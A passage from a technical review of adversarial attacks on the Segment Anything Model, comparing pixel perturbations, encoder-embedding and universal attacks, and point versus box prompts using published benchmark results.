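Huang and colleagues also repeated the attacks with MSE as the loss on KITTI, a set of 200 driving scenes, where the clean score was 0.597. With PGD, the more effective loss depended on the perturbation budget. At 8/255, the attack lowered the score to 0.191 with the training loss and to 0.106 with MSE. At 1/255, the training loss was more effective, lowering the score to 0.431, compared with 0.489 for MSE.

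PGD damaged the masks of small objects more than those of large ones. On KITTI, PGD with the training loss and a perturbation limit of 8/255 reduced the score to 38% of its clean value for the larger half of the objects and to 24% for the smaller half. At least part of this difference may come from the measure, since the same displacement lowers IoU more for a small mask.

### Ordinary noise and blur as a control

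SAM might perform poorly on altered images in general, so none of these results alone shows that the careful choice of each pixel's change causes the damage. Huang and colleagues also tested SAM on 15 ordinary corruptions, including noise, blur, snow and compression, at five levels of severity. This is the best available comparison because they used the same model, the same part of SA-1B and the same scoring as for the attacks.

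| Change to the image | IoU with the annotated mask |
|---|---|
| None | 0.911 |
| Gaussian noise, severity 1 | 0.892 |
| Pixelation, severity 5 | 0.887 |
| Gaussian noise, severity 5 | 0.751 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 0.612 |
| Zoom blur, severity 5 | 0.292 |
| PGD, 1/255 | 0.660 |
| PGD, 2/255 | 0.419 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.235 |

PGD with a budget of one level did more harm than the strongest Gaussian noise, although the noise was far larger. The corruptions follow the ImageNet-C benchmark, whose public code gives Gaussian noise a standard deviation of 8% of the colour range (about 20 levels) at severity 1 and 38% (about 97 levels) at severity 5.

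Randomly raising or lowering every colour value by 8 levels, the attack's own budget, is less than half as strong as the mildest Gaussian noise in the test, which lowered SAM-H's IoU by only about 2 points. Random noise at 8/255 would therefore probably lower IoU by no more than that, while PGD at the same budget lowered it by 68 points. For a white-box attack on SAM-H, nearly all of the damage must come from the direction of the changes. This comparison does not extend to other victim models, for which the perturbation may no longer point in a harmful direction.

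Zoom blur is the exception and does about as much damage as PGD at 4/255. It overlays copies of the image at different magnifications, which smears the edges of objects, but the reference mask doesn't change. Huang and colleagues consider SAM's failure reasonable because the image changes so much. A person would also struggle to trace an outline in the blurred image, but would have no trouble with one altered by PGD.

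The pattern was similar on KITTI, though the scores are less precise. The clean score was 0.597 in the attack test but 0.569 in the corruption test, probably because Huang and colleagues drew new random clicks for only 200 images. A difference of 0.03 on this dataset may therefore be due to chance. Gaussian noise at severity 5 lowered the score to 0.479 and zoom blur to 0.365, both well above the 0.191 after PGD.

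Qiao and colleagues tested the same 15 corruptions on 100 images from SA-1B and also found that zoom blur was by far the worst. At severity 5, SAM-H scored 0.374 with zoom blur and 0.731 with Gaussian noise. The same team measured 0.02 after PGD at 8/255. Both tests use the clean prediction as the reference, so the gap between the corruption and attack scores is probably real. Its exact size means little, however, because SAM segmented the whole image automatically in the corruption test but received a single click in the attack test.

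Qiao and colleagues' tests with covered images allow a closer comparison, because they used point prompts for both random noise and an optimized patch. When they replaced random patches of the image with noise, SAM-H's mIoU was still 0.89 with 10% of the image covered and 0.61 with 40% covered. They then optimized a single visible patch on 500 images and placed it in 100 others. It covered only 0.5% of each image, roughly 72 by 72 pixels at SAM's input size, and the mIoU fell to 0.05. The resulting masks lay mostly inside the original object but covered only about 6% of it. The 0.05 somewhat overstates the attack's strength, because it is the average of the lowest scores from each of three training runs.

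## Attacks on the image encoder that work for any prompt

An attack on one click leaves many of SAM's other masks usable, and adding more clicks to the attack soon brings little further gain. SAM reuses one image embedding for every click and box, so an attacker can avoid choosing prompts by attacking the image encoder instead. The mask decoder then combines a correctly encoded prompt with wrong image features.

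Developers who adapt SAM to a new task often keep its encoder. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) gives this as a reason for attacking the encoder, and also that a user's prompt is hard to know in advance. It says researchers had barely tested whether such attacks damage the adapted models.

### Pushing the embedding away

Croce and Hein look for the perturbation within the budget that moves the embedding as far as possible from its clean value. With $f$ for the image encoder, their objective is:

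$$\max_{\delta}\ \|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2^2$$

SAM's embedding has 64 × 64 × 256 numbers, about a million. The loss sums the squared changes in these numbers, so changing one number by 4 counts as much as changing sixteen numbers by 1 each.

The gradient of this loss is zero at the clean image, because the distance is at its minimum of zero there. The attacker therefore has to start from a slightly altered image, such as one with random noise within the budget. FGSM would not work with this loss because it uses only the gradient at the clean image.

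Embedding distance is also an imperfect measure of damage to the segmentation. The loss weights all changes to the embedding equally, but the decoder may be very sensitive to some and hardly react to others. *Robust SAM* (2025) tries to address this by attacking the encoder features that matter for both point and box prompts. It counts an attack as successful only if the overlap falls below 0.5 for both.

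Croce and Hein tested the simple version on SAM-H with 100 images from ADE20K. For each class in an image, they took the largest connected region as one object and clicked once near its centre. This gave 589 mask-point pairs, about six per image. They perturbed each image once, with 100 steps of APGD, and used the result for all of its points. The table shows mIoU (in percent) with the annotated masks for these perturbations and for a universal perturbation.

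| Budget | Perturbation computed for each image | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.86 | 59.86 |
| 1/255 | 16.71 | 58.98 |
| 2/255 | 11.63 | 45.09 |
| 4/255 | 9.42 | 20.08 |
| 8/255 | 7.33 | 11.24 |

When the perturbation was computed separately for each image, changing each colour value by one level cut the score by almost three-quarters. Allowing changes eight times as large cut it by only another 9 points.

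The attack on a known click does somewhat better at large budgets. In tests by Qiao and colleagues, it reduced SAM-H's overlap with the clean mask to 0.17 at 1/255 and 0.02 at 8/255. The encoder attack left 28% and 12% of the clean score. The comparison is rough because the images and reference masks differ, but it suggests that an attacker loses fairly little by not knowing the click. At clicks the attacker has not used, the encoder attack looks far stronger than the one-point attack of Zhang and colleagues, which left an overlap of 0.42, and about as strong as their 400-point attack, which left 0.10.

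Croce and Hein also tried to recover the masks with extra clicks, using up to four points on the object and four outside it. In their example images, this generally didn't restore the correct mask, especially at 8/255. When SAM segmented whole images automatically, some large areas of uniform colour kept their masks at 1/255 but lost them at larger perturbations.

The attack also works on SEEM, another promptable model, which accepts object names as prompts. In the examples, SEEM did much worse at finding named objects of any size at 1/255, although the attack used only its image encoder. The examples are images without scores, so they support the ADE20K result but don't measure the attack's effect on other prompts or models.

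### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation saves the attacker from running a new attack for every image. Croce and Hein compute it by adding up the embedding distances for $n$ training images:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\|f(x_i+\delta)-f(x_i)\|_2^2$$

They used 100 training images and drew 10 at random for each step. They scaled the ten gradients to the same length before adding them, since otherwise a single image with a steep gradient could determine the direction for most pixels. They used ordinary PGD instead of APGD because APGD sets its step size by tracking the loss, which makes little sense when the images change at every step. They also resized the perturbation to fit each image.

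As the table shows, the universal perturbation had almost no effect at 1/255 but came within 4 points of the image-specific attack at 8/255. It is probably weaker at 1/255 because it has to move each colour value in the same direction for every image, while an image-specific attack can choose whichever direction harms that image. A change that harms one image may not affect another, but larger changes can make up for this.

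The universal perturbations in the table come from 100 PGD steps on training images that were not in the test. For their example pictures, Croce and Hein used 500 steps on images from SA-1B. With that perturbation at 8/255, SAM's automatic mode found almost no masks in most images, and in some it returned many tiny masks that matched no object. A second random set of training images gave similar results, so the effect doesn't depend on a lucky choice of images. The same perturbation left SEEM's output mostly stable, however.

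### Making the perturbation dominate the image

*SAM Meets UAP* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) first sought a universal perturbation by extending the earlier attack on SAM's masks, switching to a new training image at every step. With a budget of 10/255, SAM's masks at random points on 100 unseen SA-1B images still had an mIoU of 59.50% with its masks for the clean images. The same attack on a single image lowered the mIoU to 0%.

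Their solution was to treat the perturbation as a picture in its own right and pass it through the encoder alone. They then used contrastive learning, a training method that pulls the features of related inputs together and pushes those of unrelated inputs apart. The related input is the perturbation added to a photograph, and the unrelated inputs are other photographs without the perturbation. The loss is:

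$$\mathcal{L}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{(a\cdot c_i-a\cdot b)/\tau}\Big)$$

Here $a$ is the embedding of the perturbation alone, $b$ is the embedding of the perturbation plus a photograph, and each $c_i$ is the embedding of one of $K$ clean photographs. Han and colleagues scale these embeddings to length 1, so each product is a cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. The temperature $\tau$, normally 0.1, controls how strongly differences in similarity count.

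Suppose there are 100 clean photographs and every similarity is 0.55, the average Han and colleagues measured between two random photographs. Each term in the sum is then 1, so the loss is ln 101, or about 4.6. After training, the perturbation's average similarity was 0.87 to its combination with a photograph and 0.34 to clean photographs, which would give a loss of only about 0.4. A low loss means that the encoder gives nearly the same output for the perturbation with or without a photograph beneath it.

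This method lowered mIoU to 15.01%. The result depended heavily on how the researchers made the related input:

| Related input | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|
| Perturbation, cropped and resized | 85.11 |
| Perturbation plus uniform noise | 81.14 |
| Perturbation with a section cut out | 75.48 |
| Perturbation with shifted colours | 61.64 |
| Perturbation plus a natural photograph | 15.01 |

Adding a photograph probably works best because that is also what happens when someone uses the perturbation. The number of clean photographs also matters. The score was 38.91% with one and 19.88% with ten.

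As a control, Han and colleagues added uniform random noise between −10/255 and +10/255, which left an mIoU of 86.97%. Nearly all of the damage from the final perturbation therefore comes from its pattern. Huang and colleagues measured a loss of only about 2 points with stronger Gaussian noise, compared with 13 points here. This may be partly because they scored whichever candidate mask fitted the annotation best. Overlap with the clean mask can also fall when noise makes SAM switch from one reasonable mask to another.

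Perturbed images had an average similarity of 0.40 to their clean versions, lower than the 0.55 between unrelated photographs. Han and colleagues suggest that all photographs share some features in SAM's encoder, and that the perturbation partly cancels them.

Han and colleagues blame the failure of their first attempt on changing the image at every step, which keeps changing the goal. Croce and Hein's universal attack casts doubt on this explanation, because it also changes images at every step and still works. But it averages over ten images and targets the embedding instead of the masks, and either difference could explain its success. Han and colleagues compared their method with an attack on masks, not with a universal attack on embedding distance, so their result doesn't show that contrastive learning is necessary. Croce and Hein's perturbation left 19% of the clean score at 8/255,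 and Han and colleagues' left an overlap of 15% at 10/255. These numbers are too close to rank the two methods, because the evaluations used different images, budgets and reference masks.

### Pulling the embedding towards another image

An attacker may want SAM to return particular wrong masks, not just bad ones. Zheng and colleagues choose a second photograph, $x_t$, and make the embedding of the perturbed image resemble the embedding of that photograph:

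$$\min_{\delta}\ \|f(x+\delta)-f(x_t)\|_2^2$$

This is the prompt-agnostic target attack (PATA). If the two embeddings matched exactly, the decoder would return the second photograph's mask for every prompt. A click on a dog might then return the outline of a chair at the same position in the second photograph. Within a budget of 8/255 the match is only partial, but on SAM-B the masks had an mIoU of 75.71% with those the attacker wanted. The choice of distance measure made little difference. Cosine distance gave 74.52%, and the Huber loss, which penalizes large errors less heavily than squaring does, gave 75.48%.

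PATA's successors, PATA+ and PATA++, add a term intended to help the attack transfer to other models.

### Why a hundred prompts get in each other's way

Before they turned to the encoder, Zheng and colleagues tried to get the same result through the decoder. They chose up to 100 random points and added up the errors for all of them:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{k}\big\|\mathrm{SAM}(x+\delta,P_k)-T\big(\mathrm{SAM}(x_t,P_k)\big)\big\|_2^2$$

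The function $T$ sets the target output to 40 for every pixel inside the wanted mask and to −10 for every pixel outside it. With 100 points in the attack, the mIoU with the wanted masks was 57.57% on those 100 points and 47.03% on 64 unseen ones, well short of PATA's 75.71%.

Attacking more points narrowed the gap in score between the attacked points and unseen ones, but it also lowered the score on the attacked points. Zheng and colleagues reason that the two scores would meet with infinitely many points. If the score on the attacked points never rises as points are added, the score on unseen points cannot exceed 57.57% with this method.

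They attribute this to a conflict between prompts. Suppose there are three clicks, and the gradient of the error with respect to one colour value in the image is +0.05 for the first click and −0.03 for each of the other two. The sum is −0.01, so PGD raises the value by a full step. The error then falls for two clicks but rises for the one most sensitive to this value. The same thing happens at millions of colour values, and each added click has its own gradient direction, so the result is a compromise that fits none of the clicks well.

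Deleting masks should cause less conflict between clicks than replacing them, because the goal is low outputs for every click. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose mask removal at an unseen point still improved slightly as the number of points rose from 100 to 400. Replacing masks requires a different shape for each object, so the same pixel may have to be inside the mask for one click and outside it for another.

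These demands are compatible, however, because the embedding of the second photograph satisfies all of them. PATA also found a perturbation that scored 75.71% within the same budget. The attack through the decoder could in principle have found it too, so the limited budget can't explain that attack's low ceiling. More likely, PGD gets stuck when it follows many competing gradients. The loss may also contribute, because it lacks the clipping that ClipMSE uses.

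Zheng and colleagues infer the conflict from the falling scores, without comparing the gradients for different prompts. Lu and colleagues offer some visual evidence for it. Their perturbations for single point or box prompts looked like shattered random noise, while those for single text prompts followed the main features of the image. Perturbations made for points and boxes had very little effect on masks from text prompts, and a perturbation made for text had little effect on the mask from a box prompt.

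Zheng and colleagues also cite MobileSAM, whose developers found it hard to optimize the encoder and decoder together and so trained only the encoder. Like MobileSAM's training, PATA matches embeddings, but it changes an image's pixels instead of a network's weights.

### A later test with much less damage

Lu and colleagues compared several of these attacks in 2024. They made and tested the adversarial images on SAM-B, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 40 steps per attack. TAP, ILPD and AA are older methods. TAP and ILPD push an image's features away from their clean values, and AA pulls them towards those of another image.

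| Attack | Method | mIoU with the annotated mask (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM with many points | Lowers outputs through the decoder | 68.07 |
| TAP | Pushes features away | 63.49 |
| ILPD | Pushes features away | 63.21 |
| PATA | Pulls features towards another image | 61.36 |
| AA | Pulls features towards another image | 61.06 |

The encoder attacks all did more damage than the attack through the decoder, which supports the case for ignoring the prompt. Pulling beat pushing by only about 2 points. But every score is far above the 7.33% that Croce and Hein measured at the same budget.

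Lu and colleagues used a smaller SAM and fewer steps, and they didn't run Croce and Hein's exact attack. Those differences can't fully explain the weaker results, because the attack with many points also looks much weaker in their test than in Zhang and colleagues' own, where it left an overlap of about 0.1. Their evaluation probably also contributes. It included box prompts and scored about 99 masks per image, many of them presumably small objects or parts of objects.

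Boxes alone don't explain the gap. Lu and colleagues used five points and three boxes per mask. If all eight prompts counted equally, the points would have averaged about 42% under TAP even if every box still gave a perfect mask. Running Croce and Hein's attack on SAM-B with Lu and colleagues' images and prompts would show how much of the difference comes from the attack. Until then, 7.33% is best treated as a result for SAM-H with one central click on a fairly large object.

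### What the prompt still contributes

An attacker doesn't need to know the prompt to attack the image encoder, but the damage to the segmentation can still depend on the prompt. The perturbation doesn't change the prompt vectors, which can still tell the decoder something about the object. A click gives one location, a box gives the object's extent, and a rough mask also gives its shape. SAM adds the mask's features directly to the image embedding, as Kirillov and colleagues describe in *Segment Anything*. The decoder could therefore recover part of an outline from a more informative prompt even when the image features are poor.

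Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that SAM 3's encoder also processes each image once, without the prompt, and passes the features to both the detector and the tracker. SAM 3 therefore still has the shared embedding that made the original model vulnerable, but they say that attacks on features weaken when the prompt is rich in information.

*Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (Shen, Liu and Ding, 2026) shows in video tests on SAM 3 that an attack's effect can differ greatly between prompt types. The user marks an object in the first frame, and the model stores the object's features in memory to find it again in later frames. The score averages mask overlap and outline accuracy. On the DAVIS dataset, with a universal perturbation of 10/255, the strongest earlier attack on mask prompts lowered the score from 92.2 to 55.4. With point prompts,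 the same attack lowered it from 72.1 to 23.9.

Shen and colleagues then attacked the stored features instead of the predicted masks. Their loss pulls the memory of the first frame towards what the model would store for a frame with no marked object. In later frames, it evens out the features that would otherwise stand out at the object's position. This lowered the score to 8.4 with mask prompts, 7.1 with points and 7.6 with boxes. Because the memory combines image features with the first mask, the attack also affects information from the prompt, which an attack on the image embedding alone leaves intact. It can do this only in video, since a single image needs no memory.

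## Point prompts compared with box prompts

Most early attacks on SAM targeted the mask it produces from a single point. Many applications use boxes instead, because object detectors can supply them and they usually give better masks. A point gives SAM's decoder only a location, while a box also gives the object's extent.

The extra information in a box improves segmentation considerably on clean images. With SAM-B, Zhou and colleagues measured higher scores for boxes than for clicks on all four of their datasets, with gaps of 9 points on ADE20K and 16 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

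### The score of a filled box

Suppose an attack made the image embedding useless, and the decoder simply marked every pixel inside the box. Take an upright ellipse of width $w$ and height $h$ in a tight box, which is the smallest box that contains the object. The intersection is then the ellipse and the union is the box:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\tfrac{\pi}{4}\,wh}{wh}=\frac{\pi}{4}\approx 0.785$$

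An egg would score 0.785 although the decoder had used nothing from the picture. Other shapes score higher or lower, and a loose box costs a little more:

| Object | Tight box | Box 10% wider and taller |
|---|---|---|
| Upright rectangle, such as a door | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Ellipse | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Triangle on a flat base | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Diagonal pencil, ten times as long as wide | 0.17 | 0.14 |

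The decoder has no such fallback when the prompt is a click. If it marked the whole image, the mask would score 0.01 for an object that fills 1% of the image.

This argument is based on geometry, not on results from SAM, whose decoder may treat a ruined embedding quite differently. Even so, it means a fairly high score with box prompts is weak evidence that SAM still finds the object's outline.

As a control, researchers could score a mask that fills the whole box prompt against the reference mask for every object in the test, and report the mean beside the clean and attacked scores. An attacked score close to that mean would suggest that the image features no longer contribute much. A much lower score would show that the attack also empties the box, in addition to hiding the object. Researchers could also measure the overlap between the attacked masks and the filled boxes, since a mixture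 of perfect and empty masks can produce the same mean.

### How DarkSAM works

Zhou and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of point and box prompts on the original SAM in their NeurIPS 2024 paper on DarkSAM, a universal perturbation. They assume the attacker has the public SAM weights but not the user's images or prompts. The attacker computes one perturbation on 100 images of his own, with a budget of 10/255.

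The attack draws ten random points or ten random boxes for each training image to cover many possible prompts. It merges the masks SAM produces for these prompts into one target region, which contains most of the objects a user might select.

The spatial part of the attack then separates object from background. Let $m$ be 1 where SAM's output for the clean image is positive and 0 elsewhere, and let $y$ be the output for the perturbed image. The attacker minimizes:

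$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spatial}}=\mathrm{MSE}\big(y\,m,\,-\tau m\big)+\mathrm{MSE}\big(y\,(1-m),\,\tau(1-m)\big)$$

The first term pulls object pixels down to $-\tau$, and the second pulls background pixels up to $+\tau$, with $\tau=1$. For a click on a dog, a dog pixel with an output of 6 gets a target of −1, and a grass pixel with an output of −10 gets a target of +1. If the attack fully succeeded, SAM would return everything except the dog. But the example masks are nearly black, which suggests that most background outputs stay below zero. An inverted mask and an empty one both have an IoU of 0, so mIoU can't distinguish them.

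The frequency part targets texture, because earlier research had found that SAM relies more on texture than on shape. A wavelet transform splits the image into coarse structure, $\phi(x)$, and fine detail, $\psi(x)$. The attacker adds this loss to the spatial one, with a weight of $\lambda=0.1$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}}=\mathrm{MSE}\big(\phi(x),\phi(x+\delta)\big)-\mu\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(\psi(x),\psi(x+\delta)\big)$$

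Minimizing it keeps the coarse structure close to the original but pushes the fine detail away. With $\mu=0.01$, the fine-detail term has a total weight of only 0.001, but Zhou and colleagues report that removing any one of the four terms weakens the attack.

Using more prompts per image strengthened the attack up to ten prompts but weakened it between ten and 100. The suspected reason is that too many random points fill the merged mask with redundant information. Zhang and colleagues' attack kept improving up to 400 points, so the best number probably varies between attacks.

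### DarkSAM's scores with points and boxes

Zhou and colleagues tested 2,000 images from each dataset on SAM, HQ-SAM and PerSAM, a version of SAM that a user can adapt to one object. All three used the ViT-B encoder. The attacked scores below are mIoU in percent, averaged over four perturbations, one trained on each dataset.

| Model | Dataset | Points, clean | Points, attacked | Boxes, clean | Boxes, attacked |
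|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | ADE20K | 65.39 | 2.91 | 74.59 | 10.15 |
| SAM | COCO | 62.79 | 6.88 | 79.00 | 16.88 |
| SAM | Cityscapes | 50.70 | 0.22 | 64.60 | 3.28 |
| SAM | SA-1B | 77.21 | 7.63 | 89.41 | 11.33 |
| HQ-SAM | ADE20K | 63.39 | 3.21 | 72.95 | 4.66 |
| HQ-SAM | COCO | 65.38 | 9.78 | 81.19 | 16.96 |
| HQ-SAM | Cityscapes | 50.25 | 3.96 | 62.00 | 12.70 |
| HQ-SAM | SA-1B | 72.89 | 8.20 | 86.80 | 17.64 |
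| PerSAM | ADE20K | 64.61 | 0.34 | 72.30 | 2.83 |
| PerSAM | COCO | 62.91 | 2.24 | 78.83 | 10.18 |
| PerSAM | Cityscapes | 51.22 | 3.37 | 64.46 | 12.58 |
| PerSAM | SA-1B | 77.93 | 0.71 | 89.32 | 13.33 |

The averages combine results that differ widely by training set. A point-based perturbation trained on Cityscapes street scenes reduced SAM's score on SA-1B to 22.11%, while one trained on SA-1B reduced it to 0.14%.

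Box prompts kept a higher score than point prompts in every row, and a larger share of their clean score. Zhou and colleagues conclude that box prompts are more robust. But box scores fell further in eleven of the twelve rows, because they started higher. The "attack success rate" in DarkSAM is the absolute drop in score, so boxes look slightly more vulnerable by that measure.

The table also changes two things at once. Zhou and colleagues computed the perturbations for the point columns with points and those for the box columns with boxes. For SAM, they also tested each perturbation with the other type of prompt. Subtracting the losses they report from the clean scores gives these values:

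| Dataset | Made with points, tested with points | Made with points, tested with boxes | Made with boxes, tested with points | Made with boxes, tested with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | 2.9 | 45.7 | 8.2 | 10.2 |
| COCO | 6.9 | 56.7 | 16.8 | 16.9 |
| Cityscapes | 0.2 | 11.0 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| SA-1B | 7.6 | 45.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 |

Box prompts protect well against a perturbation computed with point prompts, but hardly at all against one computed with box prompts. In the second case, the scores for the two prompt types differ by at most about two points on every dataset. This is probably because an attack computed with boxes has to overcome the box's information about the object's extent, and a perturbation that does so also works when the user gives only a location.

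Part of the protection from box prompts could come from SAM simply filling the box. The point-based perturbations left scores of 45% to 57% on three datasets when the user drew a box. If the average object filled about half of its box, a decoder that only filled boxes would score about the same. Zhou and colleagues don't report the control that would help show whether SAM still drew reasonable outlines or returned crude blocks. Perturbations made with boxes left scores of 3% to 17%, which are too low for box filling on ordinary objects, so these perturbations must leave much of the box unmasked.

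An attacker who doesn't know whether the user will choose points or boxes can train the attack on both. With five points and five boxes per training image, DarkSAM lowered SAM's scores to below 2% for points and to between 1% and about 7% for boxes. The training and test images apparently came from the same dataset.

Zhou and colleagues also adapted five older attacks, including Attack-SAM, to make universal perturbations. Attack-SAM lowered the scores by 1 to 13 points with clicks and by 0.4 to 3 points with boxes. The others showed the same pattern, so weak attacks do even less damage when the user draws a box. DarkSAM lowered the scores by far more, 51 to 77 points with clicks, but the comparison omits the universal attacks of Croce and Hein and of Han and colleagues. Croce and Hein's attack had already lowered SAM-H's score on ADE20K by 49 points with a smaller perturbation budget.

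For SAM-L, Zhou and colleagues report only the losses. Over eight combinations of training and test data, the average loss was 41 points with clicks and 53 with boxes. For SAM-B, the average losses over the same combinations were 63 with clicks and 66 with boxes. In example pictures, perturbations made for either model also worked on the other.

### Attacks on the encoder and on a detector's box

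An attack on the image encoder uses neither points nor boxes, so testing it with box prompts is another way to see what a box contributes. Croce and Hein prompted SAM-H with several annotated boxes from SA-1B on perturbed versions of the images. Many of the masks were almost empty. Others stayed inside the box but covered the area around the object instead of the object, and some were poor outlines that extended beyond the box.

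The complementary masks show that the decoder does not always respond to a damaged embedding by filling the box. For an egg in a tight box, such a mask would consist of the four corners and have an IoU of 0. The decoder would still be limiting the mask to the box, and perhaps even following the egg's outline, but would have reversed object and background.

The attack couldn't erase the mask when the box spanned the whole image. On a clean image, SAM responds to such a box by selecting the background. A large background region overlaps heavily with a mask that fills the box, so even a crude response would preserve much of the region. The attack did the most damage to masks of small and medium-sized objects. These observations come from example images without scores, since Croce and Hein's numerical test used only clicks. Zhang and colleagues' Attack-SAM also concentrates on clicks and puts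 its box results in an appendix.

In *Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model*, Jankowski, Sobieski and colleagues (2024) measured an attack on SAM when its box prompt comes from a detector. They chose 100 images of single people from SA-1B and gave the word "person" to Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from text. SAM then received the detector's box as its prompt, so the attack belongs with those on box prompts even though the user types a word. They kept the box fixed and changed the image to turn SAM's mask into its inverse.

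Jankowski and colleagues' main method repeats FGSM steps of one colour level, with no fixed limit on the perturbation. On average, the largest change in an image was about 12 levels. They also introduced FIGA, which changes only the 2,653 pixels with the largest influence on the loss at each step. Some of these pixels changed by almost the full range. After computing the attacks for the word "person", they tested the attacked images with two other words, for which the detector may draw a slightly different box.

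| Attack | IoU with the original mask, "person" | "human" | "man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated FGSM | 1.4% | 5.7% | 3.3% |
| FIGA | 1.7% | 19.0% | 19.0% |

A box prompt gives SAM almost no protection when the attacker knows the box. Repeated FGSM remained effective when the word in the prompt changed. FIGA lost more of its effect, perhaps because it concentrates its changes on fewer pixels. The damage from FIGA also varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of about 24 points for the new words.

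Jankowski and colleagues also tried two attacks without access to SAM's gradients. SIMBA, which tries random changes and keeps the useful ones, left an IoU of about 67% with much more visible noise. EBAD, which computes perturbations on older segmentation models, left an IoU of 93% to 96%. They suggest that EBAD was less effective because those models are too small and too unlike SAM.

The EBAD result is doubtful, however. Its mean squared error of about 29,500 would mean that a typical colour value changed by about 170 on a scale of 0 to 255. SAM is unlikely to have returned nearly the same mask for such an image, so either the error or the test probably contains a scaling mistake.

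### Changing the box and leaving the image alone

All these attacks alter the image and assume an accurate box. *BREPS* (Moskalenko, Kuznetsov and colleagues, AAAI 2026) studies the opposite case, in which the image is clean and only the box changes.

First, 2,500 paid participants drew 25,000 boxes on 500 images from ten datasets. They drew half of the boxes on phones. Each participant saw the image for three seconds, then only the target region for three more, and then drew a box on the full image. They drew from memory because seeing the exact outline while drawing would have made the boxes unnaturally tight.

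The table shows the average IoU with the annotated mask on the seven non-medical datasets, in percent.

| Model | Tight box | Box drawn on a computer | Box drawn on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileSAM | 84.0 | 80.8 | 80.0 |
| SAM-B | 82.9 | 78.6 | 76.8 |
| SAM-L | 85.8 | 82.2 | 81.3 |
| SAM-H | 85.4 | 81.9 | 81.4 |

Boxes drawn by people lowered mask quality by only three to six points on average, but the results varied a lot between people. For SAM-B, the standard deviation across participants for the same object was 13 to 17 points. On most datasets, a closer fit to the tight box was only weakly related to a better mask, so careless drawing alone doesn't explain the weaker masks.

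To see where the variation comes from, Moskalenko and colleagues kept the centre of a box fixed and tried every width and height, which takes about a million runs for one object. Quality stayed high over wide ranges of sizes and then dropped abruptly. Even within those ranges, quality fell at some sizes, and moving an edge by a single pixel could give a very different mask.

Such a search is too slow for whole datasets. SAM's output is differentiable with respect to the corners of the box, however, so a gradient can guide the search in the same way that PGD uses one for pixels. BREPS starts from the tight box $B^*$ and takes 50 steps towards a box $B$ that maximizes:

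$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dice}}\big(\mathrm{SAM}(x,B),R\big)+\lambda\,\log p\big(d(B,B^*)\big)$$

The first term grows as the mask departs from the reference $R$. The second keeps the box plausible, since without it the search could move the box off the object. Here $d$ measures how far two boxes differ in overlap, centre and proportions, and $p$ is the distribution of this difference among the participants' boxes. Reversing the sign of the first term finds the best box instead of the worst.

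| Model | Dataset | Tight box | Worst box found | Best box found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM-B | COCO | 87.0 | 67.7 | 89.8 |
| SAM-B | ADE20K | 79.9 | 42.3 | 84.3 |
| SAM-L | COCO | 87.6 | 71.1 | 89.4 |
| SAM-L | ADE20K | 79.4 | 39.2 | 83.5 |
| SAM-H | COCO | 87.5 | 74.7 | 89.0 |
| SAM-H | ADE20K | 78.0 | 49.2 | 82.3 |
| SAM 2.1, large | COCO | 87.8 | 59.8 | 90.1 |
| SAM 2.1, large | ADE20K | 75.9 | 23.4 | 81.7 |

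Moskalenko and colleagues also report an average drop of 30 points across all models and datasets. That figure is less reliable, because their scores for the heart scans in the ACDC dataset contradict each other. For SAM-B with tight boxes, they report 89.75% on 50 of the scans and 28.47% on what should be all 100. If the first score were right, the second would have to be at least about 45%, even if SAM-B scored zero on the other 50 scans.

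The penalty used to keep boxes "plausible" depends only on how far a box is from the tight one, not on whether people tend to make that error. A user might therefore draw the worst box, but this gives little indication of how often users draw one like it.

### How much of the loss box placement can explain

The losses from bad boxes and from DarkSAM are easiest to compare on SAM-B, because both papers tested it on COCO and ADE20K. The image samples differ, so only large differences in loss are meaningful. The table gives points lost relative to a tight box on a clean image.

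| Cause of the loss | COCO | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| Box drawn on a computer | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Box drawn on a phone | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| Worst plausible box found by BREPS | 19.2 | 37.6 |
| DarkSAM made with points | 22.3 | 28.9 |
| DarkSAM made with boxes | 62.1 | 64.4 |

Box placement explains none of the loss DarkSAM causes, because Zhou and colleagues took their boxes from the annotated outlines both before and after the attack. But comparing the attacks with user error shows how large a loss has to be before it matters. Ordinary errors in drawing boxes cause about a tenth of the loss that DarkSAM causes when made with boxes. DarkSAM made with points does about as much harm as an unluckily drawn box, and less on ADE20K. None of the five older attacks that Zhou and colleagues adapted lowered the score by more than 3.5 points with boxes on any dataset, which is less than users on computers lose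 through their own drawing.

A bad box could also make a perturbation more effective. A loose box gives SAM less precise information about the object's extent, and that information seems to protect SAM from perturbations made with points. DarkSAM tested perturbed images with tight boxes, and BREPS tested imperfect boxes on clean images, so neither measures the combined effect. Testing the participants' boxes on perturbed images would show whether the two losses add up or whether the protection in the point-to-box test depends on an unusually accurate box.

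## Methods that make an attack carry over to larger SAM models

Most of the damage measured so far came from white-box tests. An attacker who doesn't know which model the user runs would find it easiest to attack SAM-B and hope that the attack also damages the masks of SAM-L and SAM-H. But attacks that nearly erase SAM-B's masks lose much of their effect on the two larger models. The main attempts to improve this transfer date from 2023 and 2024. More recent research studies newer versions of SAM, and *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* reports that a perturbation trained on SAM 3 also lowers the scores of SAM 3.1.

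### How much an attack on SAM-B loses on SAM-H

In *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, Shen, Li and Wang let the attacker mark out a rectangle one third as wide and one third as high as the image. Their basic method, the sampling-based region attack (S-RA), spreads an even grid of $m \times n$ points over the rectangle. It then minimizes the average ClipMSE loss for clicks at those points:

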